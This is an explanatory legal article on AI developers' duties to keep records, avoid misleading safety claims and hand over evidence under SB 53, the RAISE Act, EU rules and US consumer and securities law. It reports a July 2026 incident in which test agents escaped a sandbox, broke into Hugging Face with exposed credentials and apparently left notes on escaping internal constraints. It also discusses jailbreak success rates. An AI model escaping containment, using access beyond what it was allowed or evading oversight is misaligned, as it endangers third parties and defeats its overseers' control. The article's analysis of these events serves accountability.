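# Duties to keep and disclose internal evidence that conflicts with a company's public safety claims

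## What the law requires, and of whom

Companies that build advanced AI models regularly make public safety claims, which include published test results, descriptions of a model's safeguards, and assurances to customers, investors and officials that a given risk is under control. They also hold unpublished material, such as full test records, incident logs and written warnings from staff. Some of this material may be conflicting evidence, meaning that it contradicts a public safety claim or would change how a reasonable reader understands it.

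A company whose own tests contradict its public safety claims usually has no direct duty to say so, because neither United States nor European Union law contains a general duty to publish unfavourable findings about an AI model. The law instead imposes three narrower duties: to keep certain records, not to mislead, and to hand over records when legally compelled. These duties have different triggers and audiences, and a company can meet all of them without the public ever learning of an unfavourable result.

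### Frontier developers and the documents they publish

The rules written specifically for AI safety bind only a small number of companies. The main American example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a company can exceed the threshold by further training a model it already has. Because starting the run is enough, a company can also qualify well before it releases a product. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

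The heavier publication duties fall only on large developers. Each must publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for and limits severe risks. The framework must cover, among other things, the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the use of outside assessors, the response to incidents, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around the company's oversight. The developer must follow its framework and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

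A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, summarising its tests and safeguards. SB 53 requires a "transparency report" with each new or substantially modified frontier model, and a system card can serve as that report if it contains the required information. A smaller frontier developer has to provide only its website, a way to get in touch, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

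SB 53's reporting duty is the nearest thing in American law to a duty to publish bad test results about an AI model, but it is narrow. The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control. A finding that a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous medical advice falls outside that definition, however bad the finding is. The developer has to publish only a summary, not the test records. The report is due when the developer deploys the model, which means making it available for outsiders to use. If a model is used only inside the company, a large developer must send the state a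 confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months, and the public gets no report.

### Three duties

The duty to keep evidence has two sources. Some statutes and codes require companies to keep particular records for a fixed period, which is five or ten years in the AI rules discussed here, even if nobody has complained. Separately, once a company can foresee a lawsuit or investigation, it has to stop deleting anything that may be relevant. Both duties apply to existing records and seldom require anyone to write down a safety concern.

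The duty not to mislead generally arises when a company makes a statement, so a company that has never claimed anything about a risk has little liability under it. SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Consumer-protection and securities law contain older and broader versions of the duty. A true statement can still mislead through what it omits, and most of the difficulty with test results comes from such omissions. Publication requirements also trigger this duty, because a large developer must say something about its catastrophic-risk tests at release, and what it says must be accurate.

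A company's duty to hand over evidence begins with a demand, which may be a subpoena (a compulsory order to produce documents or testimony), a civil investigative demand from an agency, or a request from the other side in a lawsuit. A statute can also set the requirement in advance, as SB 53 does when it gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The evidence goes to an official or an opponent in court, and the public may never see it. SB 53, for example, exempts those incident reports from the state's public records law.

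A made-up example shows how the duties differ. Suppose a large developer states in its system card that its safeguards against helping with biological weapons are reliable. Six weeks after release, an internal team finds a prompt that gets past them in four out of ten attempts.

- On keeping the result, SB 53 offers little, since its five-year rule covers only text that the company has blacked out of a published document. If the company has signed the EU Code of Practice, it has promised to keep records of this kind. If a lawsuit is foreseeable, it has to keep them anyway.
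- On misleading, the card may have been perfectly honest on the day it came out. The trouble starts if the company repeats the claim after the team has reported, and perhaps if it merely leaves the claim standing.
- On handing over, the company can wait for someone to ask, unless what the team found also amounts to a reportable incident.

Change the claim to one about medical advice for teenagers, and SB 53 drops out altogether. Consumer-protection law then does most of the work.

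### The regimes in force in December 2026

The table sets out the main bodies of law and which of the duties each one imposes.

| Regime | Whom it binds | Keep records | Not mislead | Hand over | In force? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers, with more for large ones | Only the unredacted text of published documents | Yes, on catastrophic risk; large developers also on their own framework | Incident reports; large developers also send summaries of internal-use risk | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
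| RAISE Act (New York) | The same companies, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53, with a shorter deadline for incidents | No, from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose AI models; safety duties only for the most advanced | Yes; longer for safety records under the Code | In answers to the Commission | Documents, information and access to the model on request; serious-incident reports | Yes; duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
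| Consumer-protection law | Almost any business that sells to the public | Mainly once an investigation starts or is foreseeable | Yes, on any subject that matters to consumers | Yes, by subpoena or civil investigative demand | Yes |
| Securities law | Companies that sell shares or other securities | Mainly financial records of listed companies | Yes, on anything material to investors | Yes, by subpoena | Yes |
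| Court rules on evidence | Anyone in a lawsuit or able to foresee one | Yes, from the point when the suit is foreseeable | No rule on public claims | Yes, in discovery | Yes |

California's and New York's AI laws are nearly the same. New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and signed a negotiated replacement on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same computing and revenue thresholds, ban on misleading statements and narrow retention rule as California's law. The laws differ mostly in what developers must report to officials. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when they conclude, or have enough facts to believe, that one has happened. It also requires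 large developers to file a statement of their identity and ownership with a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

The European approach gives regulators more information and the public less. Providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation since 2 August 2025, and those whose models carry "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. Providers can show compliance through the voluntary Code of Practice, whose safety chapter the European Commission describes as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Signatories keep detailed safety records but publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when needed to reduce risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code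 of Practice*.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and order corrective measures, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A legal briefing on Mondaq dates the first formal requests for information to 29 August. One set concerned safety, security and outside evaluation, and the Commission has not named the recipients. A provider that gives an incorrect or misleading answer can be fined. The AI Act does not have an equivalent of California's ban on misleading the public about catastrophic risk, and leaves such statements to general consumer law.

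The laws in the last three rows of the table are much older than the AI industry, and most of the visible enforcement so far has relied on them. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on behalf of 42 states on 12 June 2026. The IPO filing shows why the table includes securities law. Investors read the safety claims of a company that sells shares to the public, and a misleading claim can break the law even if no user relied on it. The American anti-fraud rules also cover private share sales, so they apply to developers that stay off the stock market.

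Congress may override the state laws at the top of the table. As of late November 2026, the attempts to override state AI laws had come from an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which make up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It would spare laws of general application, so the laws in the bottom three rows would stay in force. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand as well.

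### The July 2026 intrusion

Most of what follows refers to one event. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The intrusion lasted four and a half days and involved about 17,600 actions, according to the Hugging Face timeline summarised in The News International's *New details show how far the OpenAI hack went* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an intrusion that the company had detected earlier that week and attributed to an autonomous AI agent, but did not identify whose agent it was. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent ran on two of its models, the released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. A week later it added that the models had also used exposed credentials to get into four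 accounts on four other services, and a few more during other tests. OpenAI published its full investigation on 26 August, the same day as reports from two independent research firms, according to Forlini's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The first official response came on 3 August, within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, when the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of fourteen other states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They told the company to preserve its records and to stop this kind of test until it could show that the tests were under control. Alabama, one of the fifteen, issued a subpoena on 20 August, which the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced four days later. California opened its own investigation, served a subpoena in September and sued on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles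 Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Each step rests on a different duty. The letter concerns keeping records, the subpoenas concern handing them over, and the lawsuit alleges, among other things, that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

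The AI-specific rule on publication barely applied here, because SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report for a model that never reaches outside users. The unreleased model carried out most of the break-in, and OpenAI describes it as a research prototype that it never meant to release.

### What a developer has in its files

Outsiders rarely see a list of the safety records an AI company holds. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) comes close to one because its sixteen requests describe the records they demand. Together, the subpoena and the eleven categories in the earlier letter give a fair picture of these records.

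- Evaluation transcripts and scores. A transcript records what the model did during a test, step by step, and a score boils many transcripts down to a number. The published figure is usually the score. The settings matter as much as either: OpenAI ran the July test without the filters that block high-risk cyber activity in its products, so a result from it describes the model without the protection that customers would meet.
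- Drafts. The subpoena covers every earlier version of a document and treats any copy with a different note or edit as a separate document. A warning that appears in the third draft of a system card and is missing from the final one is evidence of what its writers knew.
- Red-team reports, the findings of people whom a developer asks to attack its model or get round its safeguards. Some of these people work for outside firms, which then hold copies of their own.
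- Incident logs. Alabama demanded records of the July intrusion and also of any other occasion on which an OpenAI model used someone's credentials or entered a system without permission.
- Staff objections. Request eight seeks the name of every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model test, and The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that it has no date limit.

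Although written objections are often the clearest proof that a company knew of a problem, that last request may make people slower to object, since a state could collect their names. The fifteen attorneys general had demanded in their letter that OpenAI not punish anyone for lawful whistleblowing. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for the employees responsible for critical-safety risks, and to share what comes through it with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Directors who receive these reports will find it hard to claim later that the board wasn't told.

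Both the letter and the subpoena cover notes that an OpenAI agent reportedly left for future versions of itself, with instructions for escaping the company's internal constraints. Documents written by the product itself have no real precedent in older industries. Such notes are business records like any others, but they may be stored where no records manager would think to look.

The volume of data makes all of this harder. The attorneys general quoted a press report, based on people familiar with OpenAI's training practices, that the company often runs several evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. A file that contradicts a public claim can therefore go unread for weeks.

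In the July case, though, an internal team at OpenAI had spotted an early sign. Models under test had reached the open internet by 26 May, as Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. OpenAI disclosed this in its August report and conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Its announcement of 21 July had called the test environment "highly isolated" and explained that the models had found a way out of it. The announcement did not mention that an internal team had seen models reach the internet eight weeks earlier.

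## Deciding whether a finding conflicts with a public claim

In its July announcement, for example, OpenAI called its test environment "highly isolated". The sighting in May doesn't strictly contradict that phrase, which described how the company had set up the environment, but it may contradict a reader's inference that nobody at the company had seen models reach the internet before July. Whether the sighting counts as conflicting evidence depends on what readers took from the announcement, what its writers knew on 21 July with the investigation still under way, and whether knowing about the sighting would have changed anyone's decision.

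SB 53 doesn't prescribe a procedure for working this out. The tests that courts and agencies apply afterwards imply one, in four steps.

1. Write down the claim word for word, with the place and date it appeared, and under it what an ordinary reader would infer.
2. Fix the scope and date. This means the model version, the safeguards switched on, the kind of misuse, how hard the testers tried, and whether the claim describes one past test or the product as it is today.
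3. Match the finding to that scope. A result from another version, or from a model without its filters, may have no bearing on the claim.
4. Ask whether the remaining difference is material to the people the claim addressed.

Judging the importance of a gap between a finding and a public claim is the fourth step because nobody can do it before measuring the gap. Reviewers may be tempted to start there, since deciding that the gap isn't important lets them close the file quickly.

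### What readers infer, and what supports the claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, has used the same three-part test for deception since 1983. First, a statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. Second, the FTC judges it from the viewpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. Third, it must be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company intended to mislead anyone. State laws follow the same pattern. The test in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI differs mainly in its last part, which is whether the statement works to the consumer's detriment.

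The first step of the procedure is necessary because claims are judged from the viewpoint of the reasonable consumer. If a statement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is responsible for the false one, even if its staff meant only the true one. When a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC asks how members of that group would understand it. A sentence about "mitigations" in a system card has specialist readers, while the posts that Florida quotes assure parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. An internal result could be consistent with the system card but contradict the posts.

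A company has little chance of showing that a safety claim is immaterial. The FTC generally presumes that express claims are material, and it presumes the same of claims and omissions that significantly involve health or safety.

A separate FTC rule requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If the claim mentions a level of proof ("our tests show"), the company must have at least that proof. Otherwise the FTC weighs factors such as the type of product, the harm a false claim would do, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field would expect. A company that makes a claim without this support breaches the rule even if the claim later turns out to be true.

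Under the reasonable-basis rule, staff who receive a bad test result should ask whether the company's current evidence still supports the public claim. They tend to ask instead whether the result proves the claim false, which can take weeks to answer. A new result can remove the support for a claim long before anyone can show that the claim is false. Because the rule applies before each publication, the company needs a reasonable basis every time it runs the claim.

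### Silence, half-truths and opinions

Silence alone is harder to challenge in court. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), shareholders complained that a company that stored heavy fuel oil had never warned them about a coming international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel, which threatened demand for its tanks. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Rule 10b-5(b), the main anti-fraud rule for securities, doesn't cover pure omissions, even if another regulation required the company to disclose the fact. The rule does cover half-truths, which are statements that mislead because they leave out something needed to make them accurate.

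So a developer that has never commented on its model's resistance to a certain attack, for example, doesn't breach Rule 10b-5(b) by keeping quiet about a failed test. Once it has published a good score, though, it may have to disclose the failed test too. The ruling doesn't extend to Section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers the registration statement that a company files before selling shares to the public. Under that section, a company can be liable for omitting a fact that the rules required it to include. A developer that has filed to go public, as OpenAI has, can therefore leave less out of that document than out of a blog post.

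Consumer law treats silence about danger more strictly, because silence can be unfair even when it isn't deceptive. In 1984 the FTC considered International Harvester tractors that could spray hot fuel when the driver opened the fuel cap. The company had known of the hazard for years and hadn't properly warned its customers. The Commission declined to call the omission deceptive but found it unfair, a separate offence that requires substantial injury consumers can't reasonably avoid. Florida's complaint lists failure to warn of ChatGPT's dangers as both an unfair and a deceptive practice.

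Many safety claims are opinions, such as "we believe the risk is low" or "we are confident in our safeguards". The leading case is *Omnicare* (2015), about a pharmacy company that told investors it believed its contracts were lawful. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement merely because it proves wrong. The statement can still mislead if the company omits facts about how it formed the opinion or what it knew, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The Court's examples were a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, and one that says so while knowing that the federal government disagrees.

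The Court also said that a company doesn't have to mention one junior lawyer's doubts when six senior colleagues approved, because investors know that opinions come from weighing conflicting facts. By the same reasoning, a single staff objection doesn't by itself make an AI developer's statement that "we believe the model is safe to release" misleading, though an objection from the only team that tested the risk probably does. *Omnicare* concerned a registration statement, but federal appeals courts have since applied its reasoning to other investor claims. In a 2016 case against the drug company Sanofi, one of those courts held that the company could express optimism about a drug's approval without disclosing that regulators had criticised the design of its trials.

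The vaguest public statements are what lawyers call puffery, meaning claims too vague for anyone to rely on. A test result can't conflict with "We take safety seriously" because it couldn't show the statement to be false. The distinction can be hard to apply. Florida's list of allegedly deceptive statements includes OpenAI's description of safety as core to its mission, which a defendant would ordinarily call puffery. The list also includes the claim that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing, which is much closer to a statement of fact. Florida disputes that claim by alleging that OpenAI moved up the 2024 launch of its model GPT-4o to beat Google and replaced months of testing with one week. Internal schedules and test logs could confirm or refute that allegation.

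Under securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly altering the total mix of available information. In *Matrixx* (2011), the maker of a cold remedy argued that reports of users losing their sense of smell couldn't be material until they were statistically significant. The Supreme Court disagreed, noting that doctors and regulators act on weaker evidence, but added that a handful of reports isn't automatically material. An AI developer therefore can't dismiss a finding just because the sample was small.

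### SB 53's ban on false statements

Section 22757.12(e) of SB 53 contains two bans on making a "materially false or misleading statement". One covers statements about catastrophic risk and applies to every frontier developer. The other covers statements about whether a developer has carried out and complied with its own safety framework, and applies only to large developers. Neither ban is limited to formal documents, so a press interview or a post by the chief executive can breach them, just as a system card can. The Act doesn't define "materially", and courts will presumably borrow from the older tests.

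The exemption applies only if a statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so it excludes honest but careless statements as well as carefully worded ones that the speaker knows are wrong. Legislators added the exemption late, as one of several changes meant to answer the bill's opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The same changes removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which would have let outsiders check such statements.

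Under the text, a statement that was reasonable in March is probably no longer exempt if the company repeats it in June, after a contrary result in May. Repeating a claim is making a statement, and the circumstances of the June statement include the May result. If the people who approved the June version had seen that result, they would also have trouble showing good faith.

The harder case is a result that exists but hasn't reached the people making the claim. The communications team may believe every word, and so be acting in good faith. Reasonableness then depends on whether a careful company would have asked the testers before repeating a safety figure, which it should whenever asking takes little effort. A developer with dozens of test runs in progress could argue that nobody can check everything, but it would need to show some routine for checking the claims that matter most. The exemption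 also leaves time to verify a surprising result. Spending several days finding out whether a result is real is reasonable, but it is much less reasonable to keep issuing the old figure in the meantime. The duty to correct, which has its own rules, covers whether a company must withdraw a claim that it made properly and has since left online.

SB 53's good-faith exemption applies only to subdivision (e), which bans false statements. Subdivision (a), which requires large developers to follow their frameworks, has no such exemption. Neither does FTC law, so a statement that SB 53 excuses can still be deceptive there.

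### A worked example: "safeguards stop 99% of attacks"

Suppose a system card states that a model's safeguards stop 99% of attacks aimed at getting help with a biological weapon. The figure comes from tests before release, in which 10 of 1,000 attempts succeeded. Two months later, an internal team using stronger methods succeeds in 30 of 200 attempts, or 15%.

Chance is the first thing to rule out. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. With *p* for the observed rate, *n* for the number of attempts and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson formula is

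(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This gives a range of about 0.5% to 1.8% for 10 in 1,000, and about 11% to 21% for 30 in 200. The ranges are far apart, so luck doesn't explain the gap. The two tests shouldn't be added together, because the combined rate of 40 in 1,200, or 3.3%, depends on how many attempts each team happened to make.

The intervals assume that the attempts were independent and came from one kind of attack. The second team deliberately used another kind, so both results can be correct. Whether the published sentence covers both kinds of attack depends on its wording.

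| Wording | After the second result |
| --- | --- |
| "Our safeguards stop 99% of attacks." | Fails. Readers will take "attacks" to include capable attackers, and the company now has evidence of about 85% for those. |
| "Our safeguards stop 99% of known attacks." | Fails once the second team has reported, because the company now knows its methods. |
| "Before release, our safeguards blocked 990 of 1,000 attempts using published jailbreak methods." | Survives as a record of that test, if the methods were indeed published ones. Quoting it later as proof of present protection, without the new result, risks a half-truth. |
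| "We believe our safeguards are highly effective." | Depends on whether the people who hold the belief have weighed the new result, and on what readers would assume about it. |
| "We work hard to prevent misuse." | Survives, since it gives readers nothing to rely on. |

The first wording could mislead even before the second team started, because some readers will take "stops 99% of attacks" to mean "stops 99% of attackers". An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of getting through at least once. At 15%, ten attempts give an 80% chance. A careful writer would have caught this misreading at step one of the procedure and written "attempts" instead of "attacks".

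The difference is material to an official judging the safeguards or a company deciding whether to build on the model. It concerns how a catastrophic risk is managed, so SB 53 applies. An ordinary subscriber might not care, but that is a weak defence because the FTC presumes that safety claims are material.

### Why AI findings are hard to match

In the example, the second team simply tried harder to draw out what the model can do, which testers call elicitation. A later team can nearly always do this better because new attack methods keep appearing. If every stronger attack made the old claim false, no developer could safely publish a number, but if none did, a developer could test weakly, publish the flattering result and ignore later findings. A sensible middle course is to ask whether the people readers worry about could use the stronger method. A technique that an outsider could find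 with a few days' work conflicts with a general claim. A technique that requires the safeguards' source code bears on the claim much less, unless the code leaks.

Repeated prompts make the overall success rate harder to interpret. Suppose the 200 attempts were ten prompts tried twenty times each, and two of the prompts produced all 30 successes, at 15 each. The overall rate is still 15%, but it depends on which prompts the team happened to pick, and the interval of 11% to 21% is too narrow. An attacker who learned one of the two successful prompts would succeed 75% of the time, well above both 1% and 15%.

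Version changes also cause confusion, because a company may update the model or its filters several times under one product name. A finding from a newer version doesn't contradict a dated claim about the old one, but a claim in the present tense ("ChatGPT does not...") applies to each new version. Results from a test without the product's filters, like the one behind the July intrusion, are weak evidence about whether "our deployed safeguards" work, but they bear directly on a claim about what the model itself can do.

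Developers often use another AI model as a grader to decide whether an answer counts as a success, and it makes mistakes in both directions. For the true rate in the second test to be 1%, only about 2 of the 200 attempts could have been real successes, so the grader would have had to be wrong about 28 of the 30 it flagged. A specialist could easily read 30 transcripts, and a company that hasn't read them has a weak case for claiming uncertainty. Grader errors could also have made the original figure too low. If the grader missed half of the real successes in the first test, the true rate was 2%, and reading the ten successes it caught would not reveal that. Finding the missed successes would also require reading a sample of the 990 attempts graded as failures.

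### Florida and the 20% pledge

Establishing what a company claimed can be the hardest part. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, announced a new team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute means the processing capacity used to train and run models.

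In a lawsuit filed on 1 June 2026, the Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI was to give the promised team 20% of its computing power but gave the problem only 1% to 2%. The state takes this account from an April 2026 *New Yorker* article and dates the pledge to 2022. It also quotes a researcher on the team who said that most of the team's compute came from the oldest cluster, with the worst chips.

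OpenAI's 20% and Florida's 1–2% may not measure the same thing. OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, a fixed amount to be spent over four years. That compute was for solving the problem, with the new team as the main bet and "many teams" expected to contribute. Florida's version is a share of the company's computing power, which could grow. A hypothetical company might have 100 units of capacity in 2023 and 300 a year later. If the pledge means 20 units in each of the four years, that is 6.7% of the later capacity. If it means 5 units a year, 20 in total, that is 1.7%, so the company could keep its promise and still fall within Florida's range.

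Other evidence weakens that generous reading. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never got close to 20% of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Managers routinely turned down its requests for extra processors between quarterly budgets, and OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year into the four-year period. One source said that nobody had explained how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% at first with most of it at the end. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

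Under the FTC's approach, ambiguity of that kind counts against the company that created it. Outsiders took the broad meaning, as in a 2023 South China Morning Post headline that had the new mission consuming a fifth of OpenAI's compute. Still, a promise doesn't become a false statement just because the company later breaks it. Florida's case would be stronger with proof that OpenAI never meant to keep the pledge, or that someone repeated it after managers had begun refusing the team's requests. Internal allocation budgets would show what the team got, but the complaint relies on press reports.

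The pledge also plays a smaller part in the suit than its prominence suggests. It appears in the background facts but not in the deception count's list of false statements, which covers ChatGPT's safety, reliability and testing. Texas made similar allegations about ChatGPT in October, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*.

OpenAI first responded by moving the suit to federal court on 2 July, arguing that one count depended on a federal children's privacy law (Tom's Hardware, *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*). A federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, Florida asked the state court for a temporary order that would, among other things, bar OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's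 safety. In the reply quoted in WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models and would resume only with additional safeguards, but it didn't address the compute pledge.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous framework

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Altman had said it was the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework calls for special safeguards at that level to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without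 those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53 and that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards apply only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had added a statement to that effect in the model's system card. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy, citing proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, but acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure it.

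The dispute is about two of the four steps, one of which is working out what the framework meant. The Midas Project made a fair point that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. If the system card changed the rule rather than explaining it, SB 53 would also require OpenAI to publish the modified framework and its reasons for the change.

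The other step is to match the evidence to the claim. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the model did not demonstrate long-range autonomy on proxy tests, which is a narrower claim than saying that it lacks long-range autonomy. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a reason to doubt the proxy tests, but a high benchmark rank doesn't show that a model crosses the framework's threshold, particularly when nobody has a settled way to measure it.

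The good-faith exemption might well protect OpenAI's statements about its compliance, since a company can sincerely and reasonably hold a contested reading of its own document. It wouldn't cover the separate duty to follow the framework. If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have broken that duty without making any dishonest statements. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

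## Keeping the records that standing rules require

Anyone checking OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.3-Codex would need the records of the proxy tests behind it, but SB 53 doesn't require OpenAI to have kept them. The AI rules that set retention periods mostly cover documents that a company publishes or prepares for a regulator. The table gives each rule's scope and retention period, with a federal bill for comparison.

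| Rule | What the company must keep | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Text it has redacted (blacked out) from a document that the Act made it publish | Five years, with no stated start |
| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | The same | The same; in force from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service |
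| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation, including evaluation results | Ten years after the model goes on the market, but only for the EU representative of a provider based elsewhere |
| Code of Practice, model documentation | Descriptions of the model, its evaluations and results, and its safeguards | At least ten years after the model goes on the market |
| Code of Practice, serious incidents | All relevant information gathered | At least five years from the incident or the document, whichever is later |
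| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Redacted text; the full report of each yearly compliance audit | Five years from publication for the text; for the audit report, as long as the developer has a model deployed, plus five years |

### California and New York

Under SB 53, a developer may redact parts of its safety framework or transparency report on certain grounds, such as trade secrets. If it does, it must keep the unredacted text for five years and describe, as far as secrecy allows, what kind of text it removed and why. The five years presumably run from publication, as the FRONTIER Act would specify.

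A developer therefore has fewer duties if it leaves an awkward test result out of a document than if it includes the result and redacts it. An omitted result isn't a redaction, so the developer doesn't have to mention the gap or keep the result. The ban on misleading statements limits such omissions, but an official would need the missing result to prove that one was misleading.

If a large developer promised in its framework to keep test records, SB 53 would make that promise enforceable, but record-keeping isn't among the ten topics that a framework must cover.

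New York came close to a much stronger rule. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025, would have required large developers to record the specific tests and results used in their safety assessments, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. Developers would have had to keep these records for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years.

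Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The March 2026 amendments replaced the whole article with the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains California's redaction rule almost word for word. Any summary of the Act that mentions replicable test records is therefore out of date. The new text lists the breaches that carry a civil penalty, and failing to keep redacted text isn't one of them. The state's new AI office may add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, but the provision granting that power doesn't mention record-keeping.

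### The ten-year periods in Europe

The EU AI Act's *Article 18 Documentation keeping* requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to keep documentation for ten years. Article 53, which covers providers of general-purpose models, has no retention period. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, it requires them to draw up technical documentation, including their testing process and evaluation results, keep it up to date and supply it on request.

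Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to appoint an authorised representative if they are based outside the EU. The representative must keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. The Act sets no such period for the copy that an EU-based provider, such as a French developer, keeps itself.

For companies that sign it, the Code of Practice fills this gap. The safety chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists four things to document for the EU's AI Office:

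- the model's architecture
- how the model fits into AI systems
- the evaluations conducted under the chapter, with their results
- the safety mitigations

Signatories must keep this documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, regardless of when the tests took place. If a model goes on sale in March 2026, the company can delete the record of a 2034 test after about two years. The ten-year period never starts for a model that never reaches the market, such as the OpenAI prototype that carried out most of the July intrusion.

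The Code also requires signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments, but it sets no retention period for those records and lets companies wait to compile them until the AI Office asks. Its rule on serious incidents has a shorter retention period and a wider scope, covering the chain of events, the model outputs that led to the incident, and any related pattern of near misses. The drafters explain that such information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident.

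### Whether a developer can delete a bad result

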